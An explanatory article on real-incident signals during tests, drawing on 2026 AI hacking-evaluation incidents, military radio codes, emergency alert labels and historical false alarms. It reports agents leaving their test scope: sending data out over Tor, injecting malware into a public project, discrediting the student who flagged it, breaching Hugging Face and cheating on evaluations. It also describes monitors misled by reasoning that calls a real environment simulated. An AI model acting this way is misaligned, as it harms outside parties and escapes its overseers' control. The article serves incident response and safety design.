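# Signalling a real emergency during an AI evaluation, test or drill

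## How a test becomes a real incident

Developers and governments test AI systems by giving them dangerous-looking work in settings that should be harmless. Sometimes the work causes real damage, or could, while the test is still running. On 28 July 2026, an alarm at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, warned that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was running a hacking test and had deliberately given the AI internet access, so the traffic might have been part of the test. The team had to read back through the AI's activity to find out that it wasn't, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The AI had been trying to get malicious code into a real, public software project.

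A real-incident signal is an agreed word, message or code that means what follows is not part of the test. Knowing how these tests work and how people misread them helps explain what the signal has to do.

### Terms

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. AISI builds suites of evaluations for the abilities it worries about most, including cyber-attack, chemical and biological misuse, and acting autonomously. A drill, or exercise, tests how people respond to an invented emergency while a few organisers hold the script. In a red-team test, people or software act as attackers against a real organisation or product, with the owner's permission and often without the defenders' knowledge.

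The 2026 incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all began during hacking evaluations. Many of these evaluations are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine and must find a hidden piece of data called the flag. The model works as an agent, which means it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, over many steps. It does this inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting outside systems.

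The scope of a test is the set of systems and actions that the test permits. It is separate from the sandbox, and an agent can leave either one without leaving the other. AISI's agent went far outside the scope without breaking out of its sandbox, because AISI had given it internet access. Some tests also don't specify their scope. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, reviewed four of its own incidents and found that none of the prompts had specified which systems were in scope.

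Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A monitor is software, often an AI model, that watches a system's activity and flags or blocks some of it.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

People who hear an alarm during a test can mistake a real event for part of the test (a missed emergency) or mistake part of the test for a real event (a false alarm).

When an emergency is missed, the harm continues until someone responds. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, traced an alert on 27 June to one of its hacking evaluations and let the run continue. Two weeks later, its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. At AISI, the delay came before the alert. The agents' out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, three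 days before anybody noticed, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

The harm from a false alarm is easier to overlook. A halted run yields no result, and the halt can be long. AISI's alarm was genuine, but what followed gives an idea of the disruption. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume. False alarms also wear out the staff who answer them, who after enough of them start to wait for confirmation before acting.

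Staff who stop tests more readily will miss fewer real emergencies but interrupt more tests unnecessarily. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, M the harm from ignoring a real emergency, and F the harm from stopping a test unnecessarily. Stopping is the better choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to p > F / (F + M). If a missed emergency would do 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, staff should stop the test whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above one per cent. This rule is sound but demoralising to work under, because about 99 in 100 stops for alarms near the threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary.

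Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from its own records, finding three incidents and missing a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to the original tests, and began by flagging any sign of internet access. This pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A Claude model reviewed those, and the search ended with the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The broader search caught every known case, but it produced more than two million flags per incident. That is tolerable in a search after the fact, where a flag only uses some computing. If each flag had triggered a stop call, an instruction that halts a test for everyone in it, testing would have been impossible.

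A test label, a mark on a message or record saying that it belongs to a test, saves responders a good deal of wasted work, but it can also give them a reason to ignore the activity it marks. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders were right that the activity came from an evaluation. But an event can be both part of a test and a real emergency, so responders need to ask whether the activity has stayed within scope as well as whether it is theirs.

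### Who has to get the message

A signal has four audiences: the staff, the model under test, the automated monitors, and outsiders. Each has different evidence to go on.

Staff have the most information, but it is spread across teams. The people who run an evaluation know its design, while the security team may know only that a machine is behaving oddly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May one internal team noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much that mattered. A signal to staff is therefore of little use if it stops at the first team to notice something.

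The model's only evidence about its situation comes from its instructions and whatever its tools return. In Anthropic's four incidents, the model had no internet access according to the prompt, but a configuration error had left the access open. Only the tool results could show that the instructions were false. Any warning to the model also has to arrive through its instructions or tool results, where it can look like part of the scenario. Even afterwards, it is hard to establish how a model interpreted its situation. AISI wrote in its incident report that it could not yet be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

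Software that watches network traffic can detect a strange connection without any information about its purpose. Monitors that read transcripts also get the purpose, but only as the model describes it, so they can repeat the mistake they are meant to catch. When Anthropic ran a new set of transcript monitors over its incidents, they missed the most serious one because the model's chain of thought kept describing the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true. The company's new live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour reliably, so not all monitors have this weakness.

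People outside a test see only its effects. In the AISI case, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer of the software project that a proposed change contained malware. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit him (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). Telling Demir that the change came from a test would not have made the code any safer. An outsider needs to know who is responsible, what else they have touched and whom to call. Hugging Face went without that information for several days. It disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

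### Four ways a test turns real

- The test reaches outside systems. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a Claude model attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target.
- An unrelated emergency happens during the test. On 11 September 2001, staff at the US military's north-eastern air-defence sector were taking part in a large exercise when air traffic controllers in Boston telephoned about a hijacked airliner. The man who took the call asked whether this was real or exercise.
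- A participant comes to harm. Bradley Golden, a 19-year-old volunteer firefighter, died in September 2001 in Lairdsville, New York, while he was playing a trapped victim in a training fire. Someone whose part is to need rescue has no ordinary way of showing that the need has become real.
- A drill message leaks out. On 13 January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency took an unannounced missile drill for an attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency needed 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones.

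All but the first of these examples come from outside AI, but similar problems arise in AI testing. A human intruder who broke into a laboratory's network during a hacking evaluation could set off much the same alerts as the model being tested. Test material also leaks, as when one of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in other runs found and used them.

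Better isolation would probably have kept the OpenAI and Anthropic tests from reaching outside systems. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work on AI at Meta, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut its test environment off from the rest of the world. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. But tests reached outside systems by different routes. AISI had deliberately opened its test environment, a configuration error had left Anthropic's open, and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs. A laboratory that closes one of these routes still needs a way to tell people when a test gets out by another. Isolation also doesn't help with an emergency unrelated to the test.

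### Why AI evaluations are prone to this

Evaluators design tests to resemble real situations. AISI's hacking tests, for example, run on simulated networks that mimic real ones. Evaluators are under pressure to make tests more realistic because models have begun to recognise them and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for developers, examined Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, cites that case and recommends reducing the cues that give a test away. This makes sense for measurement but complicates signalling, because it makes real situations harder to tell apart from tests, both for the model and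 for anyone reading its transcripts.

Evaluators also turn off safeguards. They learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack, so AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all ran these tests without the filters that block dangerous requests in public products. Those filters stop certain actions and alert somebody that the model attempted them, so turning them off removed one means of detecting an incident as well as a means of preventing it. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely, and OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe.

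The runs can also be long. Anthropic's involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human turn. AISI had no monitor built to follow its evaluation as it ran, and general security software alerted it only afterwards. A human team can't read every transcript. When AISI searched past tests for similar behaviour, it scanned around 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

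Some of the tasks are also close to impossible, which pushes a persistent agent to look for a way around them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI does not think this explains all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

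Perhaps the hardest problem is that evaluators expect to see alarming behaviour. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment evaluation has to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, so misbehaviour is one of the results it is designed to reveal. On 21 July 2026, a week before its own alarm, AISI reported that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The July agent attempted the same kind of attack on the open internet. The transcript of a simulated attack, which evaluators would write up as a finding, may look much like the transcript of a real one, which is an emergency.

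None of these practices was new in 2026. Saxe called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" and said the field had worked this way for years, but he thought the models had now become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. AISI similarly said that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

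## Code words and stop calls in military, aviation and emergency exercises

Armed forces and rescue services rehearse emergencies over the same radios they use for real ones, so a listener may not be able to tell whether a reported casualty is real or part of the script. Exercise organisers therefore agree beforehand on a few words to distinguish the two.

### "No duff" and "no play"

Soldiers in Canada, Britain and other Commonwealth countries say "no duff" to signal a real casualty or emergency during an exercise. "Duff" is slang for bad or false, so the phrase means something like "no fooling". In *A stupid question*, a thread on a Canadian military forum, soldiers describe the procedure. The caller names the control station, gives a call sign and says "no duff" twice. Everyone else stops transmitting but keeps listening, in case they are near enough to help. The caller then gives the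 location, so that help can set off during the call, before asking for a medical helicopter if necessary and describing the injuries and any treatment so far.

Forum posts show how soldiers pick up the phrase "no duff", though they are a poor authority on official procedure. One contributor, who had worked in a battalion headquarters, knew how to use the phrase but had never known what it meant. Another had learned on a course that "no play" had replaced it.

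"No play" comes from ACP 125, the allied manual that sets the rules for radio speech among the forces of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communication Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2001), an earlier edition of the manual, covers the term under the heading "Real or Non-Exercise Traffic". Operators use the words NO PLAY to mark messages about events that need action outside the exercise. That edition refers readers to a list of standard radio words for the definition, but the entry is blank. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communications Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2016) defines NO PLAY as meaning that the text after it concerns a real activity, typically an emergency such as a casualty.

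NO PLAY does less than "no duff", because it doesn't clear the channel. To do that, an operator says the urgency grade of the message three times. Suppose that station 92 is sending a long routine message when station 69 has a casualty. Under the 2016 rules, 69 might wait for a pause and then say: "IMMEDIATE, IMMEDIATE, IMMEDIATE. 4D, this is 69. IMMEDIATE. NO PLAY. One casualty, broken leg, grid one three four two six five. Over." The other stations then have to do the following:

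1. Station 92 stops at once, and everyone else stays silent until 69 has passed the message.
2. Station 4D, which controls the network, replies "ROGER". This confirms only that its operator has received the message.
3. If 69 has asked for an acknowledgement, 4D's operator takes the message to the officer in charge, and says "I ACKNOWLEDGE" only when that officer says to.
4. Station 92 picks up its own message from where it left off.

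On "directed" networks, stations need the controller's permission to speak. Only a message of the highest grade, FLASH, lets a station break in without asking.

NO PLAY marks a single message as outside the exercise, which continues after the message. Anyone who wants to stop the exercise has to use a different phrase.

### Real, stop and over

An emergency call can mean that a message is real, that everyone must stop, or that the exercise is over. Organisations differ in which of these meanings they assign to each phrase.

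| Call | Who uses it | What it tells listeners |
|---|---|---|
| No play | Allied forces on shared radio networks | This message is real |
| No duff | Commonwealth armies | This message is real, so keep the channel clear |
| Safeguard | Royal Navy | What follows is real |
| Real-world emergency | US disaster exercises | Someone really needs help |
| Knock it off | Aircrew in combat training | Everyone stop |
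| Terminate | Aircrew in combat training | Stop this engagement, though the wider exercise may continue |
| End ex | British forces | The exercise is over |
| Practice pan | Pilots in the United Kingdom | This emergency call is simulated |

A pilot can call "knock it off" after losing track of another aircraft, before anything has gone wrong or anyone is hurt. Pilots would probably use the call less if it also declared an emergency. Similarly, a soldier with a badly sprained ankle might not report it if calling "no duff" stopped the exercise for a thousand people.

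It also helps to have separate calls for "stop" and "the exercise is over". Forces News lists "End Ex" as military slang and calls it every soldier's favourite word, because it means they can have their first shower in weeks. People who hear it start packing up. In a real emergency they may be the nearest help, so the people running the exercise (exercise control) may want them to stop what they are doing but stay where they are.

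The phrase "real-world emergency" comes from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), the US government's guidance for emergency exercises. It's less distinctive than "no duff", but a volunteer who missed the briefing will still understand it. This matters in a disaster exercise, where hospital staff, firefighters and members of the public may be working together for the first time.

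Unlike the other phrases, "practice pan" marks the simulated case. "Pan-pan" is the international radio call for an urgent problem that falls short of immediate danger, and British pilots put "practice" in front of it when rehearsing. A pilot who forgets "practice" causes a false alarm, whereas a soldier who forgets "no duff" may lie injured while others assume the injury is simulated. Marking the simulated case therefore seems safer when someone forgets, but it suits large exercises less well, because nearly all the traffic is simulated and people would soon stop noticing a word attached to every message. The British arrangement suits a public emergency frequency, where most listeners have no part in the rehearsal. Organisers can also use both methods, marking drill messages that might reach outsiders and keeping a separate phrase for real emergencies inside the exercise. Marking the simulated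 case can still fail, as Hawaii's false missile alert showed.

### The 2023 Talisman Sabre crash

On the night of 28 July 2023, four Australian Army helicopters were flying to collect troops from Lindeman Island, off Queensland, during the exercise Talisman Sabre. One, call sign Bushman 83, flew into the sea, killing all four crew, FlightGlobal reported. The Defence Flight Safety Bureau's *Aviation Safety Investigation Report* (2025) attributes the crash to spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose their sense of the aircraft's position and movement.

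At a hearing of the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *Inquiry into the Crash of a MRH-90 Taipan Helicopter* (2025), two witnesses described the radio calls that followed the crash. One, known as D29, was in exercise control at a command post on the mainland. D29 remembered hearing the squadron's commander say words like "Bushman 83, knock it off, knock it off. Fallen angel." "Fallen angel" is a code phrase for an aircraft that has gone down, but D29 did not yet know that the helicopter had hit the water.

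D144, a safety officer on a boat one or two nautical miles west of the island, also heard "fallen angel" and understood what had happened. D144 spoke to the boat's commander, and they headed straight for the crash site without being ordered to. The other boats in the group went too. D144 estimated that they arrived nine to twelve minutes after the crash.

"Knock it off" was an order to stop, and "fallen angel" described the emergency. Neither phrase meant that the crash was real. D144 had no trouble with that, but in an exercise whose script included a downed helicopter, "fallen angel" would have needed "no play" in front of it.

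"End ex" would have been the wrong call that night. The aviation unit's safety plan relied on the other helicopters in the formation for the first response and did not include the boats. The helicopters and boats both joined the search, and command post staff helped run it until Australia's maritime safety authority took over at about 4 a.m.

All this comes from the witnesses' memories nineteen months after the crash, not from a recording. Another witness, a pilot in the formation, had already misremembered the setting of his low-altitude warning on the same flight. He told the inquiry it was 180 feet, but his helicopter's flight data showed 80. The exact wording of the radio call is therefore uncertain, though the two accounts agree on "fallen angel".

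### Rules for a spoken signal

These conventions and the crash suggest six rules for anyone who has to design a signal of this kind.

- Reserve the phrase, and never use it in play. If organisers once write "no duff" into a script to make a scene more convincing, everyone who hears it afterwards has a reason to wait and see. Casual use is less of a problem. Canadian soldiers say "no duff" in the mess to vouch for a good story, and nobody listening is likely to call a helicopter.
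- Brief it beforehand. The blank entry in the 2001 manual shows how easily people can adopt a phrase without writing down what it means. Rehearsal helps as well. Four days before the Talisman Sabre crash, the squadron had talked through what each section would do if a helicopter went down, and D29 remembered the commander who later made the radio call leading that session.
- Let anyone call it. The person who sees the trouble first may be the most junior one there, and asking for permission takes time. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board is stricter about shutting down a whole network, which only a "competent authority" may do. This seems a sensible division, since it lets everybody raise the alarm without letting everybody silence the radio.
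- Repeat it. Listeners miss words, especially when they are busy or somebody else is talking. An operator who imposes emergency silence says SILENCE at least three times and then sends the whole order again. One of the Talisman Sabre pilots applied the same idea to his cockpit. He liked to set both pilots' low-altitude warnings to the same height, because two in quick succession were harder to miss.
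- Require an acknowledgement from the person who has to act. "ROGER" tells the caller that the message arrived, and "WILCO" that the listener will also do what it asks. An order for emergency silence is an exception, because stations obey it by not answering.
- Name who may resume. After an emergency silence, stations wait for the words SILENCE LIFTED from someone with the authority to say them. Otherwise the first person to start talking again would seem to have ended the emergency.

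These rules only govern how people pass on an alarm, so somebody still has to notice the problem early enough for a call to help. The crew of Bushman 84 called "Pull up" over the radio as Bushman 83 descended. The pilot who liked paired warnings thought the helicopter was by then falling too steeply to recover, even if its crew had reacted to an alarm at 180 feet.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

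All six rules apply to the staff of an AI laboratory with little change. A team can choose a phrase, put it at the top of the test plan and let anyone use it, including contractors and the security staff on duty. The team should have different words for "this is real", "stop the run" and "the test is over", because evaluators who think the test is over may delete the sandbox along with the evidence. At Talisman Sabre, D29 photographed the command post's whiteboards to preserve them for the investigation.

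The 2026 incidents suggest that laboratories have most to learn about acknowledgement. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled July's security incident had not grasped the importance of what one team had noticed in May. In radio terms, somebody had said "ROGER", but nobody in charge had said "I ACKNOWLEDGE". A code word would have helped AISI less, because at first nobody there had noticed anything to report.

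The rules work less well when the listener is the model under test, because a developer can't really reserve a phrase for real emergencies. Models learn from enormous quantities of text, which probably include radio manuals, war novels and forum threads where soldiers joke about "no duff". Evaluators also write emergencies into their scenarios, which could use the same phrase. A newly invented phrase would have no other uses only until people began to write about it.

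If evaluators tell a model which words will mean that events have become real, the model can infer that it is probably in a test, which adds to the problem of evaluation awareness. Explaining "no duff" to soldiers doesn't have this effect, because they already know that they are in an exercise. One way to avoid the problem would be to give the model the same instruction in ordinary use as in tests, so that the instruction is no longer a clue. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a model would then believe the phrase and stop.

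Letting anyone make the call is also risky, because an agent reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, and any of these could contain the phrase by accident or because an attacker put it there. Radio operators have a similar problem with enemies who imitate friendly stations or play back old recordings. They use authentication, in which one station challenges another to give the correct coded reply. The Board suggests allowing about 30 seconds for an answer and has operators ignore a station that fails three times. A laboratory could similarly use a secret code for each run.

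An AI evaluation probably needs the code more for restarting a run than for stopping one. A fake stop call wastes some computing time, whereas a fake message that the emergency is over could lead an agent to resume attacking somebody's servers. The Board requires authentication both to impose silence and to lift it, but on a battlefield a false order to keep silent can be as dangerous as a false order to speak.

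Speed is the most obvious difference between an agent and a radio operator. A spoken call works because radio rules leave room for it. Operators keep transmissions under 20 seconds where they can, and release the talk button whenever they pause so that others can break in. For long messages, the 2001 edition of the manual adds a gap of about five seconds after every 20 seconds of speech. An agent leaves no such gap unless its developers build one. It receives a new message only when the surrounding software passes it on, usually between steps, and any command already started keeps running in the meantime. Developers can have the software check for a stop call before every command. For anything dangerous, they should also be able to cut the network connection or freeze the machine from outside, which works whether or not the model has read the message or treats it as real.

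Even so, speed wasn't the main difficulty in 2026. People had ample time to make a call during Anthropic's runs, but they didn't know there was a reason to.

Sending a model the same words three times is less useful than repeating them over the radio, because text doesn't fade or crackle. But if an agent has started other agents, each of them has to get the message. Similarly, when a military controller silences every network at once, the controllers below have to repeat the order on their own networks.

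A model's acknowledgement is weak evidence that it has stopped, because a program it launched an hour earlier may still be sending data. Staff should treat the reply as a "ROGER", which confirms only receipt, and check that the activity has stopped. A controller who orders emergency silence likewise listens for silence and doesn't wait for replies.

The rule about who may resume an exercise applies to AI evaluations with little change. A named person outside the run should decide whether to resume, because an agent that can restart itself might do so after wrongly concluding that the stop call was part of the scenario.

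## Labels that tell machines whether a message is real

People tire of hearing the same word in every radio call, but software can check a label on every message. This check is often necessary because computers pass many warnings to phones, sirens and television stations before anyone reads them.

### The Common Alerting Protocol

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is an international format for public warnings. An official writes one message, and each warning system converts it into a siren, a caption or a synthesised voice. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the data standards body OASIS, requires the sender to give every message one of five status values.

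| Status | What the message is | What receivers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | A real warning | Everyone it is meant for can act on it |
| Exercise | Part of a drill | Only the drill's participants act on it |
| System | Internal business of the alerting network | The network's own equipment deals with it |
| Test | A technical test | Everyone disregards it |
| Draft | A template or unfinished message | Nobody acts on it in its current form |

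The labels "Exercise" and "Test" are easy to confuse. "Exercise" marks a message that participants in an exercise should respond to, while "Test" marks one that nobody should respond to because it only checks the equipment. A missile drill might need both, with "Exercise" messages for the staff and a "Test" message at the end to check the warning system.

The message type is a separate field, with values for a new alert, an update, a cancellation, an acknowledgement and an error. An official who withdraws a real warning would therefore send a message with the status "Actual" and the type "Cancel".

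This is a short exercise message with invented details:

```xml
<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
  <identifier>HARBOUR-0412</identifier>
  <sender>duty.officer@example.org</sender>
  <sent>2026-12-05T09:30:00-00:00</sent>
  <status>Exercise</status>
  <msgType>Alert</msgType>
  <scope>Restricted</scope>
  <restriction>Harbour exercise participants</restriction>
  <note>Exercise HARBOUR 26</note>
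  <info>
    <category>Geo</category>
    <event>Tsunami</event>
    <urgency>Immediate</urgency>
    <severity>Extreme</severity>
    <certainty>Observed</certainty>
    <headline>EXERCISE: tsunami warning for the harbour</headline>
  </info>
</alert>
```

The urgency, severity and certainty values match those for a real disaster, so a program that skipped the fields above them could broadcast this message as a real warning. (In CAP, "scope" means who should receive the message, not what a test permits.) The headline repeats "exercise" because, as OASIS points out, some devices display only the headline.

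The status records only what the sender intended. A sender who has mistaken a drill for an attack will choose "Actual".

### Hawaii's missile alert, January 2018

At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency telephoned the officers who had just come on duty, pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played them a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle was the script for a real alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented these preliminary findings to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

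The recording therefore had two contradictory labels. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". Colleagues who heard the same recording knew it was a drill. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators could not rule out that he had known it was a drill and sent the live alert by accident.

The software would have made either mistake easy. Its menu listed live and test messages together, and it showed the same prompt for both, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes" at 8:07.

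The agency's director told the governor within two minutes that the alert was false, but telling the public took much longer. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped equipment from sending it again but did not remove it from phones already displaying it. When OASIS designed CAP, it had envisioned broadcasters passing the cancellation on to the public. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20, but it had no correction ready for the alert system. Staff had to work out which category of message to use before they could send one to phones and broadcasters at 8:45.

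The agency has since written a template for correcting false alerts and now requires two officers to approve every alert and test. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one person had misunderstood. The agency also asked its software supplier to separate test screens from live ones more clearly. The FCC's final report advised officials not to use "this is not a drill" in drills, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018).

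### The false attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. It had no label marking it as a test, and operations staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow moved to the regular display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that somebody loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact fault. During the false alarm, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

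Staff recognised the error because they could compare the display with other evidence. Two other command posts received some satellite and radar data directly, and officials there noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the Pentagon's account, in which officials judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that, eight minutes after the test data appeared, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

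The Pentagon responded by separating testing from live operations. It banned staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then moved software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Separation can still fail, as it did during another test of the same computer system, when an operator's error led a satellite station in Australia to set a switch incorrectly and transmit test data as real. The test team caught the mistake, according to a declassified document at the National Security Archive.

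NORAD's line checks could also be mistaken for attack warnings. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the line check was changed to a message about the state of the line, with no space for missiles, so that a single faulty character could no longer turn it into an attack warning.

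### The tsunami test of February 2018

At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 6 February 2018, the US National Tsunami Warning Center sent a routine test message. At least one private company released it as an official warning, according to Fortune's *New York City Is Warned of an Impending Tsunami* (2018). The notification looked real, but people who tapped it could read that it was a test.

The message had text for people and codes for software. AccuWeather, a forecasting company that sent the warning to its users, and the National Weather Service, which runs the warning centre, agreed that the text contained the word "test". They disagreed about the codes, and each had an obvious interest in blaming the other. AccuWeather (2018) argued that one part of the coding indicated a real warning and another indicated that it might be a test. Its software had treated the conflict as a real warning,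 since people might have only minutes to escape a tsunami. The National Weather Service concluded that it had coded the message as a test and that some companies' systems had failed to recognise this, according to Space Daily's *False tsunami alert sent to US coasts*.

Reports also differ on how quickly the correction came. The Hill's *National Weather Service investigating false tsunami warning* (2018) reports that all-clear messages appeared on social media within five minutes, while The Texas Tribune's *National Weather Service, AccuWeather trade blame for false tsunami warning* (2018) puts the clarification thirty minutes after the alert. They may be describing different posts. AccuWeather complained that the Weather Service also issued a corrected message in a non-standard format, and thought this had set off a second round of false warnings from other companies. If so, the correction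 repeated the original problem, because some software couldn't correctly process a message that people could understand.

The Weather Service later changed its codes, which suggests that the old ones left room for error, whoever was more to blame. Since April 2019, under National Weather Service's *Changes to Valid Time Event Codes (VTEC) and Event Tracking Numbers (ETNs)* (2018), the code for a test has looked like this:

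`/T.NEW.PAAQ.TS.W.9013`

The T at the start marks a test, whereas a real warning starts with an O. The tracking number at the end also begins with 9 in a test, so software that misses one marker can still detect the other. When the centre resumed its communications tests in January 2020, it promised Weather Service offices 48 hours' notice.

The codes were still in use in April 2026, when the National Weather Service's *NWS to Issue National Tsunami Warning Center Routine Communications Tests* (2026) asked that apps not pass a forthcoming test on to the public. The test message, the National Tsunami Warning Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026), had a title that began and ended with the word TEST.

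### Choosing a rule

If senders label only tests or only real events, a forgotten label reverses the message's meaning, as it does on the radio. Labelling both is better for machines, because software can then treat a message with no label as a mistake and send it to a person. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) does this by requiring a status in every message, with no default value.

That person still needs a rule for unlabelled messages. Someone responding to an unlabelled alert should treat it as real, since checking a false alarm does little harm compared with ignoring an attack. The choice is harder for a company about to send an unlabelled warning to millions of phones. It should call the sender first if there is time, but with a tsunami there may not be.

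The same reasoning applies when a message's text and code disagree. AccuWeather's choice to treat such a message as real was reasonable for a tsunami warning, even though it turned out to be wrong. A better approach is to prevent the conflict by having software generate both the text and the code from one setting, test or real. Hawaii's supervisor could then not have played a live script during a drill without overriding the software.

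An attacker may also forge a label, using a false "Actual" to cause panic or a false "Test" to persuade responders to ignore a real attack. A digital signature lets receivers check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Signatures are optional in CAP, and software that can't verify a signature must still process the message and should tell the user that verification failed. This makes sense for public warnings, because people could die if software discards a real one. The FCC has since told broadcasters and others who carry US emergency alerts to reject any with an invalid signature, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*.

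If a responder can't verify that an alert belongs to a test, the safe default is to ignore the test label and keep the alert, which is the opposite of CAP's default.

### A worked example for an AI evaluation

Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether a model can break into a simulated company. Beforehand, the evaluation team records the run in a register that the model can't access. The entry lists a run identifier (R-4127), the start and end times, a person to call, and the network addresses in scope. It lists addresses because a real company may have the same name as the simulated one, as happened in the Anthropic incident.

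The laboratory then attaches the identifier and a test label in three places:

- Alerts. When security software detects something odd on a machine, it looks up the machine and the time in the register and adds the matching run to the alert.
- Accounts. The team registers every account it creates for the run. If the model opens another account for itself, that account won't be in the register, and staff should treat its activity as unlabelled.
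- Network traffic. Everything leaving the sandbox passes through a gateway, a separate machine that logs each connection under the run identifier.

During the night, the security team receives this alert:

```text
Event:        large upload
Time:         02:14
Run:          R-4127
Label:        TEST
Destination:  203.0.113.40
In scope:     NO
Contact:      evaluation lead, extension 5521
```

The responder does the following:

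1. She looks up R-4127 in the register and checks that the machine and time match. This guards against a forged or outdated label.
2. She compares the destination in the gateway's log with the addresses in scope. It isn't among them.
3. She cuts the run's outside connection and calls the evaluation lead.
4. She keeps the alert open until they have established what the model uploaded, who received it and whether it caused any harm.

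Because of the label, the responder already knows whom to call without reading hours of transcripts. If the destination had been the simulated company's server, she could have recorded the alert and closed it after the second step.

| What the responder finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| Valid label, and every affected system is in scope | Records the alert and closes it |
| Valid label, but an outside system is affected | Treats it as real and calls the run's contact |
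| No label | Treats it as real and checks the register for runs that might be responsible |
| A label from a run that ended yesterday | Treats it as real and checks for a leftover program or an intruder |
| Valid label, but the team never specified a scope | Keeps the alert open and asks the team what it permitted |

A "test" label should never be enough to close an alert about an outside system. The label identifies the run that produced the activity, but the system's owner has not agreed to take part, and the damage is the same whether or not it came from a test. OpenAI's responders had correctly traced their June alert to an evaluation. The label can also be wrong about the source. If a human intruder took over a machine in the sandbox, the security software would attach R-4127 to the intruder's activity too.

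The check against scope should rely on the gateway's log, not on the model's account of what it is doing. The gateway logs a connection to a real server even if the model's chain of thought describes that server as simulated. This gives evaluators an independent record, like the direct satellite and radar data that officials compared with NORAD's display in 1979.

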